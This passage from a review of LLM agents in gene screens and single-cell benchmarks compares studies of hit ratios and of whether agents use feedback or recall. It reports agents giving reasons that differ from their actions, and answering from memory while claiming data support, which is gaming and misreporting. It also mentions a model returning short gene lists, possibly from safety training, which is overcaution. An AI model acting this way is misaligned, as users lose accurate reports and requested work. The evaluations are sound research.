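| Results only | 0.029 / 0.070 / 0.106 | 0.045 / 0.087 / 0.104 |
| Both | 0.056 / 0.084 / 0.108 | 0.060 / 0.091 / 0.114 |

Random choice would give a hit ratio of about 0.051 after 30 rounds. Adding results to the task description raised the final hit ratio by about 24% on the interferon gamma screen but only 7% on the interleukin-2 screen. On the interleukin-2 screen, the version with only results did not have a higher final hit ratio than the version with only the description. Claude v1 could therefore find most of these hits without learning from the experiments.

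The version with only results does not show what the agent can do without pretrained knowledge, because its prompt still includes gene names. If several hits belong to the same signalling pathway, the model can recall other members of that pathway and may even guess what the screen is about. This helps less with obscure genes, because a hit in a gene the model learned nothing about in training does not help it choose what to try next.

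Removing the results also changes the length and content of the prompt, so a stricter control keeps the feedback but assigns the hits to genes at random, as *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) did.

The agent's early lead did not always last. In longer runs with 128 genes per round, Coreset had overtaken it by round 20 on the non-essential hits of the interferon gamma screen (0.231 against 0.214). The agent finished ahead on the other four genome-wide screens after 30 rounds. Having the agent choose the first batch and Coreset choose the rest gave the best result on the interferon gamma screen (0.314, compared with 0.303 for Coreset alone and 0.293 for the agent alone).

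### Tools help some backbones and hurt others

BioDiscoveryAgent can use three optional tools:

- **Literature search.** The model writes search terms for PubMed, and the agent adds summaries of the top papers to the prompt.
- **Gene search.** The agent runs an enrichment analysis on the hits so far, using the pathway database Reactome, and suggests other genes from the same pathways. GeneAgent uses databases to check a finished claim, whereas this tool uses them to find more candidates.
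- **Critic.** A second prompt asks a language model to criticise the chosen genes and change the list if necessary.

The next table shows the average change in hit ratio across the six screens when the agent had all three tools. Companies do not disclose the size of most of these models, so Roohani and colleagues used the price of a million output tokens (the text fragments a model writes) as a rough proxy for size.

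| Backbone | Price | Average change with all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | $1.25 | +24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $3 | +22% |
| Claude v1 | $11 | +25% |
| o1-mini | $12 | −6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | $15 | +3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | −10% |
| GPT-4o | $15 | −11% |
| o1-preview | $60 | −29% |
| Claude 3 Opus | $75 | about −1% |

Haiku's improvement came from the gene search. Used alone, this tool raised the hit ratio on five of the six screens, while the literature search lowered it on four. Haiku often kept searching for the same few simple keywords and found irrelevant papers.

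Roohani and colleagues suggest that larger models already know much of what the tools provide. To check this, they looked at the genes that Haiku chose only when it had tools, and found that on some screens Claude 3.5 Sonnet had chosen 14–28% of them without tools. This supports their suggestion only in part, because Sonnet had not chosen most of these genes. The suggestion also doesn't explain why several larger models did worse with tools, since information they already knew should make no difference. They also remark that the literature search made the agent less exploratory and biased it towards the papers it had found, which may explain the worse results.

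The effect of tools is also only loosely related to model size. Tools hurt o1-preview far more than they hurt Claude 3 Opus, which is more expensive. Without tools, GPT-4o was slightly weaker than Claude v1, yet tools hurt GPT-4o and helped Claude v1.

With all tools, Claude v1 beat the best baseline by about 19% on average, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did without tools. When the CAR-T screen is excluded, Claude v1's lead was about 10%, compared with 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude v1 also beat Coreset on the Carnevale screen (0.054 against 0.047). For the five published screens, the older model with a pathway database and a critic was therefore a better choice than the newer model alone.

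The gene search can only suggest genes that Reactome assigns to a pathway, so it misses little-studied genes with no pathway annotation, even if they work closely with several of the hits.

Another reason Roohani and colleagues value the literature search is that it lets the agent support its choices with citations. The paper includes the start of one run on the interferon gamma screen, using Claude v1 and all tools, and the citations in it are not very informative. The search found a paper on STUB1, a gene that weakens tumour cells' response to interferon gamma. According to the model's summary, perturbing STUB1 might therefore increase production of interferon gamma, but production and response are different processes, and the screen measured production.

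A second summary recommended starting with genes for complex I, part of the machinery that mitochondria use to produce energy. The agent then listed 128 genes without including STUB1 or any gene with the prefix NDUF, which most complex I genes have. The critic wrote that the list relied too heavily on immune signalling and recommended adding other types of genes, but it then returned the same 128 genes in a slightly different order.

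This is a single run of a 2023 model, and newer models may follow their plans more closely. Still, Roohani and colleagues describe the agent's decisions as fully transparent, and this run shows that the agent's written reasons can differ from its actions.

### Different genes for different screens

Roohani and colleagues also compared the genes that the agent chose for different screens. The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, was low for every pair of screens, and they concluded that the agent's choices depend on the task and the results.

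A low Jaccard index does not by itself show that the agent responds to the task, because an agent that ignored its prompt and chose genes at random would also pick different genes for different screens. Two random lists of 640 genes from 18,939 would share about 22, for an index of about 0.02. Here too, the comparison needs a baseline of repeated runs on the same screen. The agent's good hit ratios are better evidence that it does respond to the task.

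Even a proper comparison of this kind would not measure prompt sensitivity, because the task changes. A researcher looking for regulators of interleukin-2 needs different genes from one studying tau. A test of prompt sensitivity would compare different wordings of the same task, such as "identify genes that regulate the production of interleukin-2" and "find genes that control how much interleukin-2 the cells make", which should lead to similar lists.

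The paper contains no such test, although it describes language models as "very sensitive to the prompt" when explaining why a critic might help. Such a test should also check whether the hit ratio changes, since two very different gene lists can contain the same number of hits.

### Newer models on the same kind of task

All nine backbones date from 2023 and 2024, and there seems to be no published run of BioDiscoveryAgent with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is a larger test in *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), which gave newer models a description of a screen and let them choose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, with the results of earlier rounds in the prompt. It used 20 genome-wide screens published after 2021, five of them from the Schmidt and Carnevale papers that Roohani and colleagues also used.

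Their main measure is the enrichment factor (EF), which compares the number of hits with what random choice would find:

EF = hits found / (genes tested × share of hits in the screen)

This measure counts invented gene symbols and unfilled places in a batch as tested genes, so unlike the hit ratio in BioDiscoveryAgent, it penalises hallucinated symbols. It does not count real genes that the original screen did not include.

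| Method | EF | Share of hits found | EF without results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.04 | 4.9% | – |
| Probability-of-Hit | 2.41 | 11.8% | – |
| BioBO | 2.59 | 12.2% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.39 | 7.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 20.2% | 3.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 24.6% | 4.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 | 25.2% | – |
| AssayFormer | 4.83 | 23.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, then AssayFormer | 5.67 | 27.7% | – |

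BioBO and Probability-of-Hit are newer methods related to the baselines in BioDiscoveryAgent, and they learn only from the current screen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about twice as many hits as either method. Their lead is much larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was on most of its screens, but the tests used different screens, baselines and numbers of genes, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

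The choice of screens also favours language models. Edwards and colleagues included a screen only if an earlier Gemini model could predict at least some of its hits from the description. A screen whose hits are mostly genes that nobody has connected to the topic would probably fail this requirement. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not represent genome-wide screens in general.

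The last column shows the effect of giving the models their previous gene choices without identifying the hits. Gemini's enrichment fell by 7% and that of Claude Opus 4.8 by 8%. The newer models therefore do use information about hits, but most of their success comes from pretrained knowledge, as with Claude v1 on the interleukin-2 screen.

Claude Opus 4.8 often returned fewer than the 100 genes requested, which may have lowered its score. Edwards and colleagues suggest that its safety training on biological topics may have caused the short lists.

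Edwards and colleagues trained AssayFormer, a small neural network that matched the best language model, on 1,349 older screens. It learns which genes tend to be hits together and how to adjust its choices as results arrive. It starts more slowly than a language model but improves more with feedback. The best method used Gemini or GPT-5.6 Sol for the first three rounds and AssayFormer for the remaining seven, much like the combination of BioDiscoveryAgent and Coreset.

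Past screens may be especially useful for little-studied genes. A genome-wide screen tests a gene whether or not anyone has written about it, so AssayFormer can learn from the results for a gene that has only two papers. Edwards and colleagues started AssayFormer with different numerical descriptions of each gene. After full training, its enrichment was 2.60 with descriptions derived from text by the GenePT method and 4.83 with descriptions derived from the hits in past screens. They do not report results by the number of publications about each gene, so it is still untested whether AssayFormer finds more of the obscure hits than a language model does.

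## Testing the gene-choosing agent with shuffled results

BioDiscoveryAgent's prompt contains the results of earlier rounds, but a good hit ratio does not show that the backbone learns from them. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether it does by giving the agent false results. After each round, they randomly shuffled the measured scores and hit labels among the genes the agent had tested. If 6 of 128 genes were hits, the next prompt might list 6 different genes as the hits.

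Shuffling leaves the length and format of the prompt unchanged and breaks only the link between each gene and its result. An agent that learns from its results would follow false leads, such as testing the relatives of genes that had no effect, and should find fewer hits. If it finds just as many, the true results were not helping it. Any advantage over random choice must come from the task description and the gene names, which are useful only to a model that already knows something about them. The test is informative only if the agent beats random choice when given the true results.

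### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small models

Gupta and colleagues ran the agent without tools for five rounds of 128 genes. They used four of the screens from the original evaluation and a fifth, Sanchez Down, which uses the Sanchez screen's tau data but counts only decreases. The table shows the average number of hits over five runs.

| Backbone and type of results | Interleukin-2 | Interferon gamma | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down | Total |
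|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.8 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 34.6 | 151.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as first published | 68.0 | 87.4 | 39.6 | 60.7 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 | 265.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled | 57.6 | 79.4 | 42.0 | 33.8 | 57.6 | 270.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, true | 39.4 | 44.0 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 43.6 | 182.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, shuffled | 37.0 | 51.0 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 45.0 | 195.4 |
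| Qwen 2-7B, true | 33.2 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 139.0 |
| Qwen 2-7B, shuffled | 29.0 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 24.2 | 35.4 | 150.0 |

All three models found slightly more hits in total with shuffled results than with true ones. Qwen's result is not very informative, because it did no better than random choice even with true results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, found two to three times as many hits as random choice on the interleukin-2 and interferon gamma screens, and shuffling made almost no difference. This is good evidence that its advantage on these screens came from pretrained knowledge.

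The Sanchez screen is much less informative, because the agent performed at about chance level there and so had no advantage for shuffling to remove. Roohani and colleagues had reported 60.7 hits, but when Gupta and colleagues ran the published code, they found only 31.6, about the same as random choice. Gupta and colleagues suggest that updates to the model may be responsible.

The table of results also does not report variation between runs, so a small benefit from true results could have gone unnoticed. The agent may also have chosen different genes in the true and shuffled runs, even though the numbers of hits were equal. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models show "no sensitivity to experimental feedback", but their data support only the narrower claim that the feedback did not help. Comparing the gene lists from true and shuffled runs, with repeated true runs as a baseline, would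 show whether the agent reacted to the results.

### Why longer runs gave a different answer

Roohani and colleagues had found that results did help the agent, especially late in long runs. Their test used 30 rounds of 32 genes, which gave the agent 29 chances to change its approach, compared with 4 in a five-round run. The agent also chose only 32 of its 960 genes before seeing any results, while in the five-round runs it chose 128 of 640 that way.

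The total number of genes tested cannot be the whole explanation. After 20 rounds of 32, the agent had also tested 640 genes, and by then the older Claude v1 had found about 77 interferon gamma hits with results and 67 without them. More frequent updates may have helped, since the agent could follow up on a hit before running the next hundred tests.

The two studies also used different controls. Roohani and colleagues left out the results, whereas Gupta and colleagues replaced them with false ones. This difference makes the disagreement harder to explain, because false results should hurt an agent that uses them at least as much as missing results would.

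Claude v1 also appeared to learn something when it was not told the purpose of the screen. It found more interferon gamma hits in its second ten rounds than in its first ten, although it may have guessed the purpose from the early hits.

Running the shuffled test with 30 rounds of 32 genes, on the same backbone as the short runs, would show whether the number of rounds explains the different findings. Both findings could be right, because results may help over many small rounds but make little difference over five large ones.

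### Comparison with bandits and Gaussian processes

Gupta and colleagues also compared the agent with two classical methods. Each represents genes as vectors, called embeddings, and learns from the results which vectors tend to belong to hits.

**Linear UCB** is a bandit method, designed for repeated choices between options with uncertain rewards. In its standard form, it scores a gene with vector x as

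score(x) = θᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted result, calculated with weights θ fitted to the results so far. The second term is larger for genes unlike those already tested, which A summarises. α sets how much to favour such unfamiliar genes. A **Gaussian process** predicts similar results for genes with similar vectors and is less certain about genes whose vectors are far from those of any tested gene.

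In the first comparison, the vectors came from the same small language models that served as the agent's backbone:

| Method and source of vectors | Interleukin-2 | Interferon gamma | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear UCB, Llama | 35 | 72 | 38 | 39 | 42 |
| Linear UCB, Qwen | 93 | 74 | 31 | 31 | 41 |
| Gaussian process, Llama | 147.8 | 23 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 30 |
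| Gaussian process, Qwen | 147.8 | 23 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 30 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that classical methods consistently outperform the agent. At least one of the two classical methods beat the agent with a small backbone in nearly every case, but a researcher would not know in advance which one to use. The Gaussian process did extremely well on the interleukin-2 screen and worse than random choice on the other four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is missing from this comparison, beat every method in the table on the interferon gamma, Carnevale and Sanchez Down screens.

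The two Gaussian-process rows are also identical, even though the vectors supposedly came from different models and have different lengths (4,096 and 3,584 numbers). Such different vectors would be very unlikely to produce the same averages on all five screens. Perhaps the method did not use the vectors as described, or someone copied one row into the other.

A later comparison gives a stronger case for Linear UCB, which found 110, 98, 51, 75 and 87 hits on the five screens. This was more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet found on every screen, even by the original published figures. The vectors in this comparison appear to be the Achilles embeddings, which describe each gene by 808 numbers from the Cancer Dependency Map, a project that measures how the loss of each gene affects cancer cell lines. Linear UCB therefore had experimental data that Claude did not. The result shows that such data are valuable,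 but not that Linear UCB would do better than Claude with the same information.

### Letting the model choose only the seeds

A language model that has useful background knowledge but learns poorly from results can be paired with another method. Gupta and colleagues built a hybrid called LLMNN (LLM-guided Nearest Neighbour). In each round, the model reads the task and the earlier results and names only five seed genes. Software then fills the batch with the untested genes closest to each seed in the Achilles embeddings, dividing the places equally among the seeds.

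The next table compares total hits over the five screens for the hybrid and a version of BioDiscoveryAgent that could search the same kind of gene vectors. "Without reasoning" means the model named its seeds without first writing a reflection and a plan.

| Backbone | Agent with gene search | Hybrid | Hybrid without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 225.2 | 436.5 | 367.8 |
| Qwen 2-7B | 173.2 | 398.2 | 359.2 |
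| Qwen 2.5-14B | 247.3 | 412.0 | 316.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 193.9 | 425.8 | 386.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 293.2 | 416.0 | 453.6 |

With every backbone, the hybrid found far more hits than the agent, and it did about as well with the small Llama model as with Claude 4 Sonnet. Gupta and colleagues give no shuffled results for Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o mini, so these figures do not show whether either model can learn from feedback on its own.

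Linear UCB, which uses no language model to choose genes, found 421 hits in total. Much of the hybrid's success comes from the interleukin-2 screen. On the other four screens together, Linear UCB found 311 hits and the best hybrid found 274.

A published run on the interleukin-2 screen shows how the hybrid can work. The first batch contained 13 hits, but the model counted only 11 and reported that their scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.82, although some were negative. It then named the first five hits on the list, in order, as its next seeds. The second batch contained more than 50 new hits. Many were genes for ribosomes, RNA processing and other basic cell machinery, so a separate score for non-essential genes would be useful here too.

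To check that the language model was contributing, Gupta and colleagues replaced its seeds with random ones, and the total fell from 453.6 to 240.4. However, random seeds use neither the earlier results nor the literature. A fairer control would be a simple program that picks five of the hits so far, as the model did in the published run. If that program did as well from the second round on, the language model would be useful mainly for choosing the first seeds.

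The hybrid may have an advantage for little-studied genes, because a seed's neighbours depend on the vectors, not on how many papers mention them. The first batch in the published run included obscure genes such as VWA8 and ZNF729, but Gupta and colleagues do not report how many of the hits were little-studied.

The hybrid did less well in a later, broader test. On the 20 screens that Edwards and colleagues used, it had an enrichment factor of 2.39, slightly below BioBO's and about half that of Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

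### Newer models can use their results

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the shuffled test with newer models and a different kind of data. The data came from Cell Painting, a method that stains several parts of the cell, photographs them, and measures thousands of features such as brightness and texture. The agent had to find genes whose loss changes one particular feature, choosing 100 of about 8,000 genes in each of ten rounds. The test covered ten features, with ten runs for each.

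| Information given to the agent | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Task and shuffled results | – | 18.4 |
| Task and true results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| Task, true results, other image features and a running list of hypotheses | – | 31.4 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits on average. Sonnet 4.6 found about 11 more hits with true results than with shuffled ones, and it did better with true results on all ten features. The control is sound on the main point because it shuffled results only within a batch, which kept the number of hits in each round the same. The gain must therefore depend on which genes were hits.

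The agent did somewhat worse with shuffled results than with none, although the average difference was not statistically significant. On the feature with the largest effect, it found 43.1 hits with true results, 17.0 with none and 12.5 with shuffled ones. The false hits probably led it to test genes from the wrong families. Comparing true results with shuffled ones therefore slightly overstates how much feedback helps. The gain over no results, about 9 hits on average, is a fairer measure.

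The agent's prompt also helped it find patterns by listing the five most common prefixes among the hits' gene symbols, such as POLR for parts of an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and advising it to test genes with similar names. Because this list came from the hits, the shuffled control cannot separate the list's effect from that of the model's own interpretation of the results. Running the agent without the list would show how much the list contributed to finding patterns.

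One likely reason Sonnet 4.5 gained little from true results, according to Wainrib and colleagues, is that it often proposed genes that were not available for testing. In runs with feedback, these made up 45% of its proposals, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. They call these hallucinations, but the genes were real and often from sensible families. The model did not keep to the list it was given. Software replaced these genes with random ones, so much of what the model had learned did not affect which genes were tested.

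This cannot explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nothing in the earlier test, because BioDiscoveryAgent asks for replacements when a gene is not available. The cause could be the weaker model, the smaller number of rounds or the different data. But the results for Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the negative finding was not limited to the oldest models.

Feedback made less difference in the genome-wide screens of Edwards and colleagues than in the Cell Painting test. Hiding which genes were hits lowered the enrichment of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, by 9%, from 4.00 to 3.65. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had similar losses. In the Cell Painting test, leaving out the results reduced Sonnet 4.6's hits by 30%. One likely reason is that a screen's description often names a drug or a process with a large literature, while a feature such as the average brightness of one stain in the nucleus gives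 the model much less to recall and so more to gain from results.

Results made more difference for AssayFormer, the network trained on past screens. In one screen that Edwards and colleagues chose as an example, its fourth batch contained 11 hits when it had the results for the first 300 genes and 7 when it did not.

In *PRINCIPIA*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini compare pairs of results, write hypotheses about the difference, and revise them as new results arrived. The hit ratio on the interferon gamma screen was 0.114 with this guidance and 0.107 without it. On the Scharenberg screen, it was 0.308 with guidance and 0.270 without. These comparisons do not show whether the model would have done as well with plausible hypotheses built on shuffled results.

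*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) reports a smaller difference in tests on 36 sets of protein measurements. A procedure controlled by Claude Opus 5 scored 0.391 on a normalised measure of recovery when the data were split at random, while fixed selection rules scored between 0.380 and 0.384.

All the gene-screen tests also make feedback easier to use than it would be in a laboratory. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) points out that the shuffled tests replay finished screens and do not let the agent use part of its budget to remeasure a gene. In a real screen, some apparent hits are noise, and an agent that immediately tests all the genes related to them could waste a large part of its budget.

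### Learning a system whose names are hidden

In the Cell Painting test, the agent still relied on pretrained knowledge to use its results. After finding a hit in a protein complex, it tested the other members, which it could identify only from pretraining. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) hid the names to find out what agents can learn from experiments without such knowledge.

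The SciGym benchmark uses 350 published mathematical models of biological systems, such as signalling and metabolic pathways. A simulator replaces the laboratory. The agent receives a list of the molecules in a system, but not the reactions between them. It can change the starting amounts, observe how every molecule's concentration changes over time, and analyse the data in Python. It must submit the missing reactions after at most 20 turns of experiments and analysis.

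To prevent the agent from recognising a published model, Duan and colleagues replaced each name with a random four-character code, removed descriptive notes and shuffled the order of the parts. In a simple system, an enzyme E binds a substrate S to form a complex ES, which then releases a product P:

E + S ⇌ ES → E + P

With coded names, the agent has to work out from the concentrations that two molecules combine into a third. It can still use general knowledge, such as the fact that enzymes often work this way, but it can't answer from memory of a particular pathway.

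Duan and colleagues tested six models on the 137 smallest systems, each with fewer than ten reactions. A predicted reaction counted as correct only if it had exactly the right ingredients and products. A stricter score also required the right modifiers, molecules that change a reaction's speed without being used up. The last column shows how far the submitted model's simulated concentrations were from the true ones, so lower is better.

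| Model | Reactions (F1) | Reactions with modifiers (F1) | Simulation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

The best model recovered about a third of the reactions, and all six did significantly worse as the systems became more complex. The evaluation did not include the 213 larger systems, some of which have hundreds of reactions. The proposed reactions often fitted the data the models had collected but failed to predict what would happen from new starting amounts. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

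Hiding the names works in SciGym because the agent can observe every molecule. In a gene screen, the agent has no measurements for untested genes, so without their names it would have no basis for choosing among them. The agent has nearly the same problem with a little-studied gene. Even if it interprets its results perfectly, it has no reason to test that gene next unless the gene's symbol indicates its family, or another source, such as past screens, connects the gene to one of the hits.

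## Single-cell analysis when the evidence is removed or reversed

An agent analysing a finished single-cell data set receives a table and a question and returns one answer, so there are no rounds of feedback to shuffle. To test whether the answer came from the table, researchers can edit the table so that it supports a different answer, or none, and run the agent again. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applies this test to questions from the BAISBench benchmark.

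In *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025) built BAISBench. They had GPT-4o write 193 multiple-choice questions from the findings in the papers of 41 single-cell studies. An agent receives the study's data and a short background, then picks from four options. Five graduate-level bioinformaticians each answered a fifth of the questions, and the best agent scored about as well as they did. The choice of underlying language model affected the score more than the software around the model.

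Luo and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at extracting insights from data, but stronger models may also remember more published findings. In *HeurekaBench*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbic (2026) gave GPT-5 the BAISBench questions without any data, and it got 53% right. It got 35% on their own benchmark, for which they checked each finding by running code on the study's data.

### How the researchers edited the data

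Zhang and Li looked for BAISBench questions that a single calculation on the data can settle. They pre-registered this calculation, which they call the reference statistic, for each question. Only 22 of the 193 questions qualified. For four of these, the original data did not support the benchmark's answer. In one case, the gene in the answer was missing from the files, and in another, two cell types were tied. Excluding these four left 18 questions from 13 studies.

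For each question, they made three edited versions of the data:

- **Unchanged evidence.** They shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. The correct answer stays the same.
- **Withdrawn evidence.** They deleted the gene in question, removed a group of cells needed for a comparison, or made the candidate groups equal in size. The data no longer settle the question.
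- **Reversed evidence.** They swapped the values of two genes, moved a gene's expression to another cell type, or removed many cells of one type. The data now support a different option.

Zhang and Li then recalculated the reference statistic on every file and accepted a version only if the result was as intended. Single-cell files often store several copies of the same measurements, so Zhang and Li also edited and checked the raw counts. Otherwise, an agent could have found the original values in another part of the file.

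Smaller traces can also reveal an edit. During development, a file name stored inside a compressed file alerted one agent to a swap. To prevent this, Zhang and Li ran every version, including the original, through the same program, which removed such traces and any summaries calculated before the edit.

The study tested six agents. Three used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5. Two used OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. The sixth was Biomni, a biomedical agent, with Sonnet 5. Biomni ran once on each version and the others ran three times. None had web access. Each agent had to give an answer, state its confidence and judge whether the data supported the answer.

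### The missing PECAM1 gene

One question is which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) was the marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. The reference statistic is each gene's average expression in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 has the highest value in the original data, and it was the answer in all 16 runs.

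For the withdrawn version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data. All 16 runs still chose PECAM1 and got full marks, and only the three Haiku runs stated that the data were not enough to answer the question. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but chose it as "the only option left", because it could rule out the other three genes as well-known markers of other cell types.

For the reversed version, the researchers swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 had the highest value in endothelial cells. Five runs switched to PAX7, and the other 11 still answered PECAM1. The benchmark's answer key still listed PECAM1, so those 11 got full marks and the five whose answer matched the data got none.

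### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine the three tests into one measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). Let a(E), a(W) and a(R) be the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data. Let c be the correct answer for the original data, and c′ the answer that the reversed data support.

EGA = P(a(E) = c, and [a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags the missing evidence], and a(R) = c′)

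An agent therefore gets credit for a correct answer only if it also reacts when the evidence is removed and follows the evidence when it is reversed. A stricter version of this rule requires the agent to flag the missing evidence, not just change its answer.

The same runs divide correct answers into groups:

| Group | When evidence is withdrawn | When evidence is reversed | PECAM1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
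| Derived | Changes its answer or flags the gap | Gives the new answer | 3 |
| Eliminated | Keeps its answer without flagging the gap | Gives the new answer | 2 |
| Recalled | Keeps its answer without flagging the gap | Keeps the old answer | 11 |
| Reacts to withdrawal only | Changes its answer or flags the gap | Keeps the old answer | 0 |

In a few other cases, the agent chose a third option on the reversed data or gave no answer. EGA counts only the derived group, so it is 3/16 (19%) for the PECAM1 question.

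A single run cannot show which group an answer belongs to. Two agents could both load the original file, calculate the expression of PECAM1 and answer PECAM1, even if one would have switched to PAX7 had the data supported it and the other would have answered PECAM1 regardless. Their code, output and explanations on the original data can be identical, so anyone grading that run has to give them the same score, even after reading every step. Zhang and Li's proof is based on this argument. Unpublished data would not distinguish the two agents either, because both could have learned the answer from other papers.

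The group names only label patterns of behaviour. Opus 5.5 described its choice on the withdrawn data as elimination, but its runs count as recalled because it also kept PECAM1 when the evidence was reversed. Each classification combines separate runs, so some differences may be due to chance.

EGA also requires more than using the data. An agent can measure the three remaining genes, find that none is typical of endothelial cells, and choose the fourth. Although it used the data, it gets no credit unless it also reports that the fourth gene is missing. This is a reasonable standard for a scientific report, but the share of runs that follow reversed evidence is a better guide to how often the data determine the answer.

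### High accuracy with and without data

The table shows the results for the 18 questions as percentages. The fourth column is the share of runs in which the agent said the question could not be answered from the withdrawn data. The fifth is the benchmark score the agent still received on those data.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Flags withdrawn evidence | Score on withdrawn data | Follows reversed evidence | EGA |
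|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| Average of the three | 95 | 83 | 35 | 77 | 61 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100 | – | 28 | 72 | 67 | 39 |

The Claude agents answered 83% of the questions correctly without seeing any data, and seeing the data raised their score by only 12 percentage points. Without the data or the study background, they still scored 78%, so most of the answers came from general knowledge of the subject.

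When the evidence was removed, the Claude agents still received 77% of the available points. They flagged the missing evidence in 35% of these runs, but still gave the original answer in 84% of the flagged runs. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Random variation does not explain these changes, because answers on the version with unchanged evidence agreed with the original answers 98% of the time, as often as two runs on the same file did.

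Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but the highest EGA. It also answered the fewest questions correctly without data, which may be why it followed the data more often. Part of its lead in EGA comes from cases where it changed its answer after the data were withdrawn but didn't explain why. Under the stricter version of EGA, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%. The negative relationship between accuracy and EGA was not statistically significant, and six agents and 18 questions are too few to conclude that weaker models generally follow evidence better.

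Results also varied by question type. Without data, the Claude agents answered 96% of the marker-gene questions correctly. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it least often (17%) on questions about which genes change between conditions, such as healthy and diseased tissue, but there were only two such questions.

The problem seems to extend to longer analyses. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, lists several recurring failures in multi-step single-cell work, including replacing the evidence in the data with expectations from the literature.

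### When should an agent distrust its data?

Keeping the original answer is sometimes reasonable. In another question, Zhang and Li moved the expression of RHO from rods to cones, the two main types of light-sensitive cell in the eye. RHO is the gene for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein of rods. Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in cones, flagged the column as possibly mislabelled, and answered "rods" based on known biology.

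A rough calculation supports this choice. Suppose the chance that a human retina has more RHO in its cones than in its rods is one in a million, and the chance that someone mixed up the labels is one in a thousand. Either would produce the same surprising table, so a labelling error is about a thousand times more likely. Sonnet's suspicion was also correct in a sense, because the researchers had changed the values.

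The wording of some questions also favours the original answer. The PECAM1 question asks which marker "was used" in the tendon, and the real study used PECAM1, whatever the edited file contains. Luo and colleagues' example prompt allows agents to use outside knowledge for some questions.

Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology. They give three reasons why this does not explain most of their results:

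- Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict between the data and known biology.
- Agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%, compared with 61% overall).
- Agents applied their doubts selectively, to exactly the measurements that contradicted the expected answer.

The first reason is the most convincing. An agent that suspects a labelling error should report it, as Sonnet did, so that the user can check the file. The second reason is weaker because it relies on only seven questions, two of which allow another defensible analysis. The study also has no human baseline for the edited data. If experienced biologists kept the original answer about as often as the agents did, the 61% would be much less worrying.

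### Hiding the gene names

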